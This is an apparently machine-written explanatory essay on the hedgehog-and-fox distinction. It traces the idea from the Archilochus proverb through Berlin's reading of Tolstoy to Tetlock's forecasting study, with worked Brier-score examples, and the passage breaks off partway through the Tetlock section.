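# The Hedgehog and the Fox, from Berlin's Tolstoy to Forecasting Research and Theories of Superintelligence

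## The Greek proverb and how forecasts are scored

A hedgehog is a thinker who explains as much as possible by one central idea, while a fox draws on many ideas and fits them to the case. The names come from a line of Greek verse from the seventh century BC. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin used them in *The Hedgehog and the Fox* (1953) to describe a conflict in Tolstoy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later used them in his study of political experts (1984 to 2005), which compared how well the two types forecast.

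The distinction is relevant to superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, because claims about such a system's power over history are forecasts. Many of those claims also rest on a single idea, so a finding about hedgehogs might apply to them, if it applies to theories at all.

### The line and the fable

The Greek proverb πόλλ' οἶδ' ἀλώπηξ, ἀλλ' ἐχῖνος ἓν μέγα means "the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog one big thing." Scholars credit it to Archilochus, a poet from the island of Paros, and it is fragment 201 in Martin West's edition of the early Greek iambic and elegiac poets. The rest of the poem is lost, but the line survives in a collection of proverbs by Zenobius, a Greek sophist, who wrote that both Archilochus and Homer used it.

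The attribution to Homer is odd, because the line is in iambics and Homer's epics are in dactyls. In a note to Berlin's essay, the editor suggests that Zenobius meant the *Margites*, a comic epic that ancient readers attributed to Homer and that probably came later than Archilochus. Both poets may have been repeating a common saying. The editor leans towards thinking that Archilochus used it first, partly because of the metre and partly because Archilochus often wrote about encounters between animals.

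Erasmus translated the line into Latin as *Multa novit vulpes, verum echinus unum magnum* in his *Adages*, a collection of proverbs he first published in 1500 and kept enlarging. Renaissance naturalists used the book as a source of animal lore. Conrad Gessner took the proverb from it for the hedgehog article in his 1551 natural history, according to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City.

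The line does not establish which animal is better off. "Big" may be a hint in the hedgehog's favour, but the line describes no hunt or outcome. Berlin called these "dark words" and allowed that they might mean only that the fox, despite his cunning, cannot get past the hedgehog's one defence. Erasmus preferred a similar reading. He wrote that a fox has many tricks against hunters but is often caught anyway, whereas a hedgehog rolls itself into a ball of spines that the dogs cannot bite.

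To support this, Erasmus retold a fable in which a cat takes the hedgehog's place. A fox boasts to a cat that it has a bag of tricks, and the cat admits to having only one. While they are talking, a pack of hounds arrives. The cat goes straight up a tree, and the hounds surround the fox and catch it. Erasmus concluded that one plan is sometimes better than many, provided it is sound and works. La Fontaine, who put the story into French verse in 1678, likewise advised having only one plan, but a good one.

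The cat's success depends almost entirely on that condition. A cat whose only trick was to hide in a hole would have done no better than the fox. Other old stories favour the fox. The Renaissance fabulist Laurentius Abstemius replaced the cat with a hare proud of its speed, and had the fox reply that its own cunning had kept it alive more reliably. In the same entry, Erasmus told a story from Plutarch in which a leopard shows off its spotted coat and the fox answers that it has that variety in its mind, where it is worth more.

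### Three things called "hedgehog"

The word now covers a writer's vision of the world, a person's score on a questionnaire, and a theory built on one idea.

Berlin's hedgehogs are writers who relate everything to a single central vision, and his foxes are writers who pursue many ends that may be unrelated. He called Dante a hedgehog and Shakespeare a fox, the kind of judgement a critic makes by weighing what an author wrote. Tetlock's hedgehogs are people whose answers to a set of questions place them towards one end of a scale, so a researcher can check whether their scores correlate with anything else about them. A theory can also be hedgehog-like, whoever holds it. One example is "All history is the history of class struggle". A single account like this, meant to explain all or much of history, is usually called a grand theory.

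Evidence about one of these need not apply to another. If people with hedgehog scores forecast worse, on average, than people with fox scores on a particular set of questions, it does not follow that any given one-idea theory is false. Someone with a very foxlike score can hold such a theory. For example, a biologist may be eclectic about everything else and still think that natural selection accounts for nearly all adaptation in living things. Newton's theory of gravitation is about as hedgehog-like as a theory can be, and astronomers used it to predict eclipses and the return of comets. But its success does not show that people who like single explanations would be any good at predicting elections. It is also hard to see how a forecasting score could bear on a literary work such as the *Divine Comedy*.

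A person's style of thinking could still affect which theories they accept, how confident they become in them, and how readily they give them up. But these causal claims need evidence.

### The Brier score

A forecast in ordinary language is hard to score. "The government may well fall this year" is compatible with the government falling or surviving. Researchers therefore ask for probabilities. In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same events, and the organisers score these forecasts once the outcomes are known.

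The most common score comes from the weather. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tackled a problem that had irritated meteorologists for half a century. Under many marking schemes, a forecaster could do better by playing the system than by announcing what he really expected. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a scheme that would give him no reason to do so. His score takes the gap between the stated probability of each possible outcome and what happened (1 if that outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), squares the gaps, adds them up, and averages over all the forecasts:

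P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here n is the number of occasions, fᵢⱼ is the probability stated on occasion i for outcome j, and Eᵢⱼ is the 1 or 0. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who says there is a 75% chance of rain, and so a 25% chance of none. If it rains, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

If it stays dry, the same forecast scores (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. A forecast made with certainty scores 0 if it is right and 2, the worst possible score, if it is wrong.

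Because the errors are squared, a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by announcing the probability he believes. Statisticians call such a score "proper". If he believes that the chance of rain is p but announces f, his expected score is 2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)². The first term comes from his own uncertainty, and he can't change it by announcing a different number. The second is zero only when he announces what he believes. Someone who believes 75% and says 75% expects a score of 0.375, while someone who believes 75% but says 100% to sound decisive expects 0.5. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

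A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a well-informed forecaster who says 75% should expect to score 1.125 about one time in four. The score becomes informative over many forecasts.

Brier scores from different studies are not always comparable, because many researchers score yes-or-no questions with only one of the two squared gaps, which halves the result. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses this version, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the successful 75% forecast a score of 0.0625. On this scale, constant fifty-fifty guessing earns 0.25, which would be a respectable score on Brier's. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) halves the sum and makes it negative, so that higher is better. In one of its examples, a forecaster gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning a football match and 25% to each of the other two results. Brazil wins, and the forecaster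 scores −0.1875, where Brier's own formula would give 0.375.

### Calibration, base rates and discrimination

A forecaster can score poorly in two different ways, and the difference matters for any claim that one type of thinker forecasts better.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated at 80% if the events they gave an 80% chance happen eight times out of ten. If those events happen only five times out of ten, the forecaster was overconfident.

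Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain before most wet days and 20% before most dry ones discriminates between them, while one who gives 40% every day does not.

The base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of similar cases. If 10 out of 50 comparable governments fell within a year, the base rate is 20%. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a government will usually be less accurate if he picks a number other than 20%.

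In a small example in Brier's paper, it rained on three of ten occasions. The actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 1 − (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.42. Those constant forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because it rained on 30% of the occasions. But they don't discriminate at all between wet and dry occasions, so nobody could use them to decide when to carry an umbrella.

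Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the arithmetic behind this, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in 1973:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score, here 0.42, that a person would get by always stating the base rate. It depends only on the events. Calculating the other two terms requires grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency of rain in each group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the frequency of rain in each group and the overall base rate. Each squared gap counts twice, once for rain and once for no rain. If a person always says 30%, all the forecasts fall into one group. The frequency of rain in that group equals both the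 stated probability and the base rate, so both terms are zero.

Here are four invented forecasters facing ten days, three of them wet:

| What the forecaster says | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0% every day | 0.18 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 60% on five days, including all the wet ones; 0% on the rest | 0 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 90% on those same five days; 10% on the rest | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

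The forecaster who says 90% and 10% is badly overconfident, since it rained on only three of the five days when he said 90%. He still scores better than the perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 30% every day, because he can partly tell wet days from dry ones.

His fault is also easier to correct. The meteorologists Yuejian Zhu and Beth Ebert point out that a statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration, which weather forecasters call "reliability". Anyone with a long enough record of this forecaster's predictions could read his 90% as 60% and his 10% as 0%, and the corrected forecasts would score 0.24. No such correction can improve discrimination, which weather forecasters call "resolution". If a forecaster said the same thing before wet days and dry days, his forecasts contain no information that a correction could use to tell them apart.

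The grantmaker Open Philanthropy found something like this imbalance in its own staff's predictions. Of 2,850 predictions, the 743 that had come due scored 0.217 on the halved scale, against 0.250 for chance. The staff were reasonably well calibrated, except that they were overconfident when they claimed to be at least 90% sure. They attributed their modest lead over chance mostly to calibration and thought they had more room to improve on resolution. Being well calibrated is therefore less of an achievement than it sounds, and a study that reports only calibration leaves out resolution, the more useful half of forecasting.

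### Trend extrapolation and the choice of comparison

Base rates suit events that either happen or do not. For quantities, the simple rule is trend extrapolation, which assumes that a quantity will keep changing as it has been. If a town has 50,000 people and has been growing by 1,000 a year, this rule gives a forecast of 55,000 in five years.

Both rules are easy to apply and require no expertise, which makes them good baselines for judging experts. A person who has studied a country for twenty years ought to be able to forecast its future more accurately than someone who only counts past cases or extends a trend line.

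Both rules still require judgement. A base rate depends on which cases the forecaster counts as comparable. The figure for "comparable governments" will change if the forecaster includes only coalitions, only governments in that country, or only those in a recession. Even a well-chosen base rate can be slightly off for the period being forecast. Brier calculated that a forecaster who relied on a long-run rain frequency of 20% during his ten occasions would have scored 0.44 instead of 0.42. Merkle and Hartman describe a worse problem in tournaments that mix elections, epidemics and stock prices. A base rate for "the first answer listed" has no real meaning across such questions, and the measured calibration and discrimination change with the order in which the organisers happened to list the answers.

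Trends leave just as much room for disagreement. Suppose a quantity has gone from 100 to 200 to 400 in successive years. One forecaster expects it to rise by 200 every year, as it did last year, and predicts 1,400 after five more years. Another expects it to keep doubling and predicts 12,800 from the same three numbers. The two forecasts are much closer after one year (600 against 800), so a short record of success for either method is weak evidence about its long-range forecasts. For an event with no clear precedent, people can disagree even about which past cases or which graph to start from, and that choice may largely determine the forecast.

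## Berlin's reading of Tolstoy, 1953

Berlin wrote his essay to solve a puzzle about *War and Peace*, the novel Tolstoy finished in 1869 about several Russian families during the wars against Napoleon. Tolstoy repeatedly interrupts the story to argue about what causes historical events, and the Second Epilogue, which ends the book, is all argument. Many readers have wished he had left these passages out. Flaubert, who admired the novel, complained to Turgenev that Tolstoy repeated himself and philosophised.

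Tolstoy himself thought the passages mattered. In a draft quoted in VoegelinView's *Consciousness, Memory, and History in Tolstoy’s War and Peace*, he called the epilogue's ideas the "inevitable conclusions of seven years of work". Berlin agreed that they were serious and wanted to know what sort of mind had produced them. A shorter version of his essay, from 1951, was titled "Lev Tolstoy's Historical Scepticism", which describes the subject better than the later title does.

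### Two classes of writer

The essay opens by sorting writers into hedgehogs, who have a single central vision, and foxes, who pursue many ends that may even contradict one another. Berlin's hedgehogs were Dante, Plato, Lucretius, Pascal, Hegel, Dostoevsky, Nietzsche, Ibsen and Proust. His foxes were Shakespeare, Herodotus, Aristotle, Montaigne, Erasmus, Molière, Goethe, Pushkin, Balzac and Joyce.

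Whether a writer is a hedgehog or a fox depends little on how much the writer knows. Hegel wrote about logic, art, religion, law and the history of the world, but he is a hedgehog because he fitted them all into one system.

Berlin's best illustration is Dostoevsky's 1880 speech about Pushkin, which presented Pushkin as the prophet of a great Russian mission to mankind. Berlin thought the speech was eloquent, but that readers could learn a good deal about Dostoevsky from it and almost nothing about Pushkin, because Dostoevsky, a hedgehog, had mistaken Pushkin, a fox, for another hedgehog.

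Berlin warned that the division between hedgehogs and foxes becomes absurd if a reader applies it too strictly, and he described his hedgehogs as hedgehogs "in varying degrees".

Berlin could not readily say whether Tolstoy saw one thing or many, even though Tolstoy had written more about himself and his opinions than almost any other European author. Berlin resolved the difficulty by separating Tolstoy's gifts from his beliefs, proposing that Tolstoy "was by nature a fox, but believed in being a hedgehog".

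If Berlin is right, Tolstoy is a poor guide to his own work, because he judged it by a standard that did not suit it. For example, by the time he published *What Is Art?* (1897–98), Tolstoy held that good art should pass on simple religious or universal feelings. In a footnote he classed his own fiction as bad art, except for two short stories. That judgment covered *War and Peace* and *Anna Karenina*.

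### Leaders and causes in *War and Peace*

Two of Tolstoy's claims about history matter for Berlin's thesis: that leaders do not direct events, and that the true causes of events are too many and too small for anyone to grasp.

Tolstoy's main example for the claim about leaders is the battle of Borodino, which the French and Russian armies fought outside Moscow in 1812. He goes through Napoleon's written orders one by one and concludes that the troops carried out none of them. Napoleon was too far away to see the fighting, and by the time an order arrived the situation had changed. Tolstoy portrays Kutuzov, the Russian commander, as the wiser man because he knows how little he can do and mostly lets events take their course.

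According to VoegelinView's summary of the Second Epilogue, each person in a battle makes decisions that depend on countless decisions by others, so no commander can be said to cause what his army does. Tolstoy thought it truer to say that the army controlled Napoleon.

Tolstoy then criticizes how historians explain events. Those who write about a single nation usually credit its leader, those who write about many nations credit the interplay of several leaders and forces, and historians of culture credit ideas and the books that spread them. Tolstoy compares these explanations to those of peasants wondering what makes a locomotive move. One says a devil moves it, another says it moves because its wheels go round, and a third credits the smoke blowing away behind it. The wheels and smoke are real, but neither drives the engine.

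Tolstoy drew on calculus in his account of historical causes. A mathematician can find how far a falling stone travels by treating its motion as a sum of infinitely small steps. Similarly, Tolstoy wrote, historians could hope to reach the laws of history only by starting from infinitely small units, the inclinations of individual people, and learning to add them together.

The mathematician can do the sum because he has a formula for the stone's speed at each instant, but nobody has a formula for the inclinations of half a million soldiers, and Tolstoy did not suggest how to get one.

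### A gift for refutation

Berlin's essay is about a tension in Tolstoy, who demolishes every grand theory of history he examines yet longs for one that is true. Tolstoy insisted that historical laws must exist and that historians should look for them, although a sceptic might conclude that history will never be a science if the causes are too many and too small to grasp.

The critic F. F. Seeley, one of several surveyed in VoegelinView, objected that Tolstoy never justified treating history as a science and never clearly defined what he meant by the cause of a human action. This objection also supports Berlin's reading, because a man who demands laws of history without arguing for them probably wants them for some other reason.

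Berlin found the reason in Tolstoy's divided mind. Tolstoy was extraordinarily good at seeing what makes each person or moment unique. At Borodino he sends Pierre Bezukhov, a civilian in a white hat, wandering among the guns, where Pierre sees smoke and frightened or cheerful men but nothing that resembles the battle in the history books. The same perceptiveness that made Tolstoy a great novelist also made him very good at refuting theories, because he always noticed what a general formula had left out.

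In Berlin's reading, Tolstoy wanted a single principle that would make sense of everything, but he could not stop seeing the exceptions to every theory, including any he might have liked to believe.

Tolstoy's writing on free will contains the same conflict. He argued that human actions obey laws, as everything else does. But he also wrote that a man who has learned this with certainty "does not and cannot believe it". The man feels free each time he has to choose, however often reason tells him that he could not have acted otherwise, and he could not live for a moment without that feeling. On Berlin's reading, Tolstoy held that history is determined and that people need the illusion that it is not.

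### Joseph de Maistre and the old man at Colonus

The later part of the essay compares Tolstoy with Joseph de Maistre, a Catholic writer from Savoy who represented the King of Sardinia in St Petersburg from 1803 to 1817. The two seem to have had nothing in common. Maistre hated the French Revolution, defended the authority of the pope, and thought that social order depended on the executioner. In his last years Tolstoy preached that nobody should ever use violence.

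Tolstoy read Maistre while writing *War and Peace*, and some of his borrowings are visible in the novel. Maistre had said that a lost battle is a battle one believes one has lost. On the eve of Borodino, Tolstoy's Prince Andrei tells Pierre that the Russians lost at Austerlitz because they told themselves early in the day that they had lost.

Berlin thought the likeness between Tolstoy and Maistre went much deeper than borrowed remarks about war. Both men despised the idea that clever people could understand society by scientific reasoning and then rearrange it. Both were sharp observers whose criticism could undermine almost any theory, yet they wanted some simple truth that such criticism could not undermine. Maistre found it in the Church, while Tolstoy looked for it in the Gospels and in the lives of peasants.

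The borrowing is good evidence that Tolstoy read Maistre attentively. It is weaker evidence that the two had the same cast of mind, and on that point the reader has to rely on Berlin's judgment. But the comparison does show that two people can agree that reason cannot explain history and still adopt opposite doctrines, so scepticism alone does little to determine what else a person believes.

The essay closes with Tolstoy in old age. From about 1880 he taught a single doctrine of Christian love, manual labour and non-resistance to evil, while living on his family's estate and quarrelling with his wife about how to put it into practice. In 1910, aged 82, he left home in secret and died soon afterwards at a railway station. Berlin's last sentence compares him to Sophocles' Oedipus, a desperate old man "beyond human aid, wandering self-blinded at Colonus". In Berlin's view, Tolstoy had found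 the one big thing he wanted but could not ignore everything that failed to fit it.

The picture is moving, but it should not count for much as evidence, because an unhappy old age fits many theories of what was wrong. Tolstoy's misery also had more ordinary causes, including a long fight within his household over his diaries and copyrights.

### What Berlin did not claim

Berlin used novels, letters and diaries to interpret Tolstoy, not to study forecasting. He did not ask whether foxes are right more often than hedgehogs about elections or wars, or propose a way to find out.

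Berlin did not treat either type as better than the other. He counted Plato, Dante and Dostoevsky as hedgehogs and Aristotle, Shakespeare and Pushkin as foxes, and it would be hard to say which list is more distinguished. In the essay, Tolstoy suffers because he had the gifts of a fox but believed in being a hedgehog. A writer of either type whose beliefs suited his gifts would presumably have been spared this.

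Berlin later told the philosopher Ramin Jahanbegloo that he had never meant the classification very seriously. He called it an "enjoyable intellectual game", but added that every classification throws light on something. It is therefore a mistake to cite the essay as an argument for thinking like a fox.

### Historical inevitability

This kind of argument is easier to find in Berlin's other work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he published an essay in 1930, while still an undergraduate, that criticised the search for one method or theory to explain all of experience. He later used the name "monism" for the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way of finding it, and that all the true answers fit together. He thought this belief was false, and dangerous in politics. Liberty can conflict with equality, or mercy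 with justice, and there is no formula for deciding which should give way.

A hedgehog is not necessarily a monist. Proust could relate everything in his novel to a single vision without believing that all human values are compatible. But Berlin thought monism was among the great errors of Western thought, so he was clearly not neutral about single explanations.

In *Historical Inevitability*, a lecture published in 1954, Berlin applied this suspicion to the view that history follows a fixed course, which a thinker can discover and use to predict what comes next. Williams (1998), in *Berlin, Isaiah (1909–97)*, describes him as an opponent of "necessitarian interpretations of history". Berlin's moral argument was that if impersonal forces determine what everyone does, it makes no more sense to blame a tyrant than to blame a man for falling ill. His psychological argument was that people believe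 in inevitability because it gives them an excuse, both for doing terrible things in the name of history and for doing nothing.

Berlin argued that nobody can consistently think of human beings without thinking of them as making choices, so a person who really accepted determinism would have to give up most of what he means by a human being. He did not claim to have shown that determinism is false. Tolstoy had noticed something very similar about free will, but he concluded that historians should give up their belief in freedom even though they feel free. Berlin thought that a historian who did so would no longer be describing people.

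The lecture still does not amount to a case for foxes. Dostoevsky, one of Berlin's hedgehogs, fiercely defended free will, and a thinker with many ideas could be a determinist about all of them.

### The statesman's eye for the particular case

Berlin comes closest to praising the fox when he writes about political judgement. His main text on the subject began as a 1957 BBC talk, which his editor had to reconstruct from notes and a recording, according to The New York Review of Books. Berlin begins by asking what it is to have good judgement in politics, and Hörcher (2026) follows his answer step by step in *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history*.

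Berlin doubted that there could be the science of politics that Hobbes and Spinoza thought a statesman needed, with tested hypotheses and laws. He compared the statesman to a doctor, who has to know medical science but also needs experience and natural aptitude to treat an individual patient. Richelieu, Washington and Bismarck were very different men who used different methods, but they shared an ability to understand a particular situation "in its full uniqueness". Berlin likened this to how trainers know their animals or conductors their orchestras.

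The ability includes a sense of what will happen next. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Berlin says that a person with judgement grasps "what leads to what" and "what the result is likely to be" when particular people face particular circumstances. This claim about forecasting, which he makes in passing, implies that people who attend to the individual case foresee consequences better than people who apply a theory.

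In an extract from the talk, printed by Maclean’s as *Political scientists IV*, Berlin says that successful statesmen share this kind of understanding with "the great psychological novelists", and that theoretical geniuses such as Newton and Einstein conspicuously lack it. This is nearly the same gift that he had found in Tolstoy. It also resembles the wisdom that Tolstoy gave to Kutuzov, who cannot explain events but has a feeling for what is possible. Berlin credited statesmen with more power than Tolstoy would have, since he thought that Bismarck changed the course of events.

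Even here the distinction between hedgehogs and foxes is not sharp. "The Sense of Reality", Berlin's 1953 essay, names writers who explore human life at the depth he thought understanding other people requires. Hörcher lists them as Pascal, Dostoevsky, Proust and St Augustine. All except St Augustine are on Berlin's own list of hedgehogs. So a writer can have one central vision and still see individual people very clearly.

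Lenin raises a similar problem. Hörcher groups him with Stalin and Hitler as leaders who followed an abstract theory into tyranny. But in the Maclean's extract, Berlin seems to credit Lenin with the practical gift too, "despite the huge weight of theory" he carried. If so, a man may be a hedgehog in his doctrine but a fox in his daily decisions.

Berlin's examples cannot show that this kind of judgement works. He chose his good statesmen from those who had already succeeded, and it is easy to credit a success to good judgement afterwards. He also believed that the consequences of political action are largely unpredictable, which makes a good outcome poor evidence of good judgement. Comparing Washington with Hitler is also weak evidence about theory itself, because the two differed in nearly everything else.

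Smith (2024), in *Isaiah Berlin and the Aesthetics of Judgment*, raises a related problem. Berlin sometimes describes judgement as a skill, which a person could presumably learn, and sometimes as a taste or intuition that a few people happen to have. Smith thinks Berlin never sufficiently distinguished the two. Berlin also did not say how to choose between two people with judgement who disagree. If two great historians give rival accounts of the same event, the better account apparently comes from the historian with the better feel for the subject, and Smith points out that one can show this to a reader but not prove it.

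Berlin did at least apply the view to himself. Hörcher met him in Oxford in the 1987–88 academic year, when Hungary was still under communist rule, and asked him what people there should do. Berlin replied that he could not help, that the people affected would have to find the answer themselves, and that knowing the history of political thought gave him no special standing to advise them.

### Disputes over Berlin's Tolstoy

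Many of the scholars who disagree with Berlin about *War and Peace* object to his view that Tolstoy was a determinist. VoegelinView divides them into two groups. Some, including Nicola Chiaromonte and Donna Orwin, think that history in the novel is contingent, meaning that events follow no law and could have gone otherwise. Orwin thinks this is why human reason cannot grasp history. Others, such as Edward Wasiolek, attribute a religious view to Tolstoy. Wasiolek reads him as saying that people become free when they stop trying to control the world and become fully conscious of it, and that they learn from history to resign themselves to God's grace.

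Gary Saul Morson, a scholar of Russian literature at Northwestern University, has developed the idea of contingency furthest. In *Hidden in Plain View* (1987), he argues that the oddities of *War and Peace* are deliberate. According to Stanford University Press's summary of the book, Morson thinks that every narrative falsifies events by making them seem to lead somewhere, and that Tolstoy built his novel to avoid this. In the novel, each moment has more than one possible outcome, and chance and small ordinary actions shape much of history. The critic Andrei Zorin, quoted in First Things' *Open ending*, counts the book among the best studies of the novel.

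Morson (2013), in *Prosaics and Other Provocations*, turns this into a general approach to literature and social science. He distrusts any account in which every detail proves to have been part of a design. In a 2019 essay, excerpted in Never Yet Melted's *War and Peace, Published 150 Years Ago* (2019), he writes that Tolstoy's contemporaries knew him as a *nyetovshchik*, a man who says no to every prevailing opinion.

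If Morson is right, Berlin's puzzle largely disappears. Tolstoy would be opposing theory both when he shows Pierre lost in the smoke and when he mocks historians, so there would be no divided mind to explain. Tolstoy strongly supports this reading in the novel's first epilogue, where he writes that if reason could govern human life, life would become impossible.

Morson has since divided Russian writers into groups of his own. His latest book contrasts the wonder of the great novelists with the certainty of the radical intelligentsia and the Bolsheviks, and strongly favors the novelists. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books asked whether the comparison was fair. That is a good question, since we would expect Tolstoy and Dostoevsky to look wise beside party ideologues.

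The best reply on Berlin's behalf is the end of *War and Peace*. The closing chapters of the Second Epilogue call for a history modelled on the natural sciences, and the last paragraph compares this change with the Copernican revolution. Just as astronomers had to accept that the earth moves although nobody feels it, Tolstoy writes, people must now "renounce a freedom that does not exist". It is hard to read this as the work of someone who thought the future was open at each moment. The calculus passage also counts against Morson's reading, because a writer who rejected all theory would have no use for a method of finding the laws of history.

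Berlin's critics have answers to this. VoegelinView suggests that Tolstoy described a science of history to show that it was absurd, since nobody could ever collect the infinite number of facts it would need. In a draft, Tolstoy also says that his view "necessarily establishes" the existence of freedom, on the basis of immediate consciousness rather than reason. But he chose to end the published book by denying freedom, which should probably count for more than a draft.

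Berlin and Morson disagree partly because Tolstoy could have written the same battle scenes under either of two beliefs. Borodino would look like chaos to Pierre, Napoleon and everyone else in it whether every event has causes too small and numerous to trace or the outcome was truly open. Scenes like this therefore cannot show whether Berlin or Morson is right. Only the passages of argument can, and on the whole they support Berlin's reading.

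Berlin's psychological explanation is harder to assess. He attributes Tolstoy's observations to the fox's gift and his theorising to the hedgehog's belief, so almost any page will fit. The thesis would be doubtful if Tolstoy had been content with his scepticism, but the religious writings of his last thirty years show that he was not, and that he wanted a single truth. They do not show that this wish, or a conflict with his gifts, produced his theory of history. Tolstoy had served as an artillery officer at the siege of Sevastopol in the Crimean War, and he could instead have learned there how little a commander controls.

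## Tetlock's study of political experts, 1984 to 2005

Berlin praised political judgement without saying how to test for it. Philip Tetlock, then a young psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, took up that problem in 1984, when American experts disagreed bitterly about how to deal with the Soviet Union. The MacArthur Foundation supported his early research, and a National Academy of Sciences committee on preventing nuclear war assisted it, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) recall in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

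### Arguments that events could not settle

In a public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) said that liberals in those years were certain that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous fool, and conservatives were certain that the Soviet Union would last. Then Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and within seven years the Soviet Union was gone. Advisers on both sides explained away their wrong predictions and kept their theories. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people keep the same beliefs whatever happens.

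Political experts are hard to prove wrong, and Tetlock explains why in "Quantifying the Unquantifiable", the opening chapter of his book. Reagan's admirers say that his missile-defence programme hastened the end of the Cold War, while his detractors say that it wasted billions and could have set off a fierce escalation. To choose between them, a historian would have to know what would have happened without Reagan. The same difficulty arose over Iraq while Tetlock was still writing. Supporters of the 2003 invasion had predicted that troops would find weapons of mass destruction. When none turned up, some said that the search should go on or that the weapons had gone to Syria, and others said that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the right mistake to make.

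An expert might have a good excuse for any single miss, so Tetlock asked many experts many questions and scored them all by the same rules. He expected special circumstances to cancel out over thousands of forecasts. He wanted good judges to pass two kinds of test. The first compared their beliefs with what happened, and the second checked whether those beliefs were consistent with each other and changed with the evidence.

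### Thirteen statements

Tetlock already had a way of measuring how people reason, regardless of whether their conclusions are right. In the 1970s he and the psychologist Peter Suedfeld had scored political speeches and diplomatic messages for "integrative complexity". A passage scores low if the speaker sees only one side of a matter, higher if he recognizes several, and highest if he also explains how they fit together or trade off.

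Another psychologist, Arie Kruglanski, had developed a questionnaire on the "need for closure", the desire for a firm answer and the dislike of ambiguity. Tetlock took eight statements from it and added five about politics, scholarship and decision-making, including one about Berlin's hedgehog and fox. He then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that tend to go together and estimates how strongly each reflects an underlying trait. The main trait he found was the hedgehog-fox dimension.

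The blog post *Quiz* converts the resulting weights into points. Agreeing with a statement scores the points shown here, and disagreeing scores the same number with the opposite sign.

| Statement, paraphrased | Points |
|---|---|
| I am more of a fox than a hedgehog | +7 |
| I dislike questions that have many possible answers | −6 |
| I am eager to hear other opinions even after I have made up my mind | +5 |
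| In most conflicts I can see how both sides could be right | +5 |
| We are closer than many think to simple explanations of politics | −5 |
| People give up good ideas too soon more often than they keep bad ones too long | −5 |
| Politics is more like a cloud than like a clock | +4 |
| I prefer dealing with people whose opinions differ a lot from mine | +4 |
| I make important decisions quickly and confidently | −4 |
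| Scholars are more likely to exaggerate complexity than to underestimate it | −3 |
| People who cannot make up their minds annoy me | −3 |
| Clear rules and order at work are essential | −2 |
| I often see so many options that a problem becomes confusing | +1 |

Totals run from −54, the perfect hedgehog, to +54, the perfect fox. Experts near the middle are hybrids of the two.

When responding to the statement with the most weight, people classify themselves, so the score depends partly on how they like to see themselves. Four of the statements, worth 17 of the 54 points, are about what the world is like, although Tetlock often summed up his findings by saying that how experts think matters more than what they think. Whether politics is more like a cloud than a clock, for example, is a vague question of fact that a person could get right or wrong.

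### What the scale lost from Berlin

Berlin thought Tolstoy's talent and ideal were in conflict. Tetlock's scale cannot identify such a person because it combines answers about what people are like and answers about what they believe into a single score. An expert might call himself a hedgehog (−7) and think that simple explanations of politics are within reach (−5), but also be eager to hear other opinions (+5), see both sides of most conflicts (+5), and prefer to deal with people who disagree with him (+4). His total would be +2, about the same as that of a person with no strong leanings, though Berlin would have considered the two very different.

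In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner also drop Berlin's neutrality between hedgehogs and foxes, using "hedgehog" as shorthand for the thinking style with the worst predictive record in the study. If that were the definition, the finding that hedgehogs forecast badly would be true by definition. The finding is informative only if "hedgehog" means a certain score on the thirteen statements, which someone could have and still forecast well.

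Tetlock kept some respect for the hedgehog outside politics. In the opening chapter, he notes the irony that scientists prize the tenacity to reduce surface complexity to underlying simplicity, yet this trait was associated with poor judgement in his study.

### The questions and the count

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Most of the questions were about the next one, three or five years. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives examples from 1988, when he asked whether apartheid in South Africa would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Gorbachev, and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf.

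Most questions offered three possible futures. *Experts make bad predictions* (Keenan, 2006) quotes a *New Yorker* review that describes them as the status quo continuing, more of something, such as political freedom, or less of it. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts rated each possibility from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. They also answered questions outside their specialties, so the same person could be an expert on one region and what Tetlock called a "dilettante" on another.

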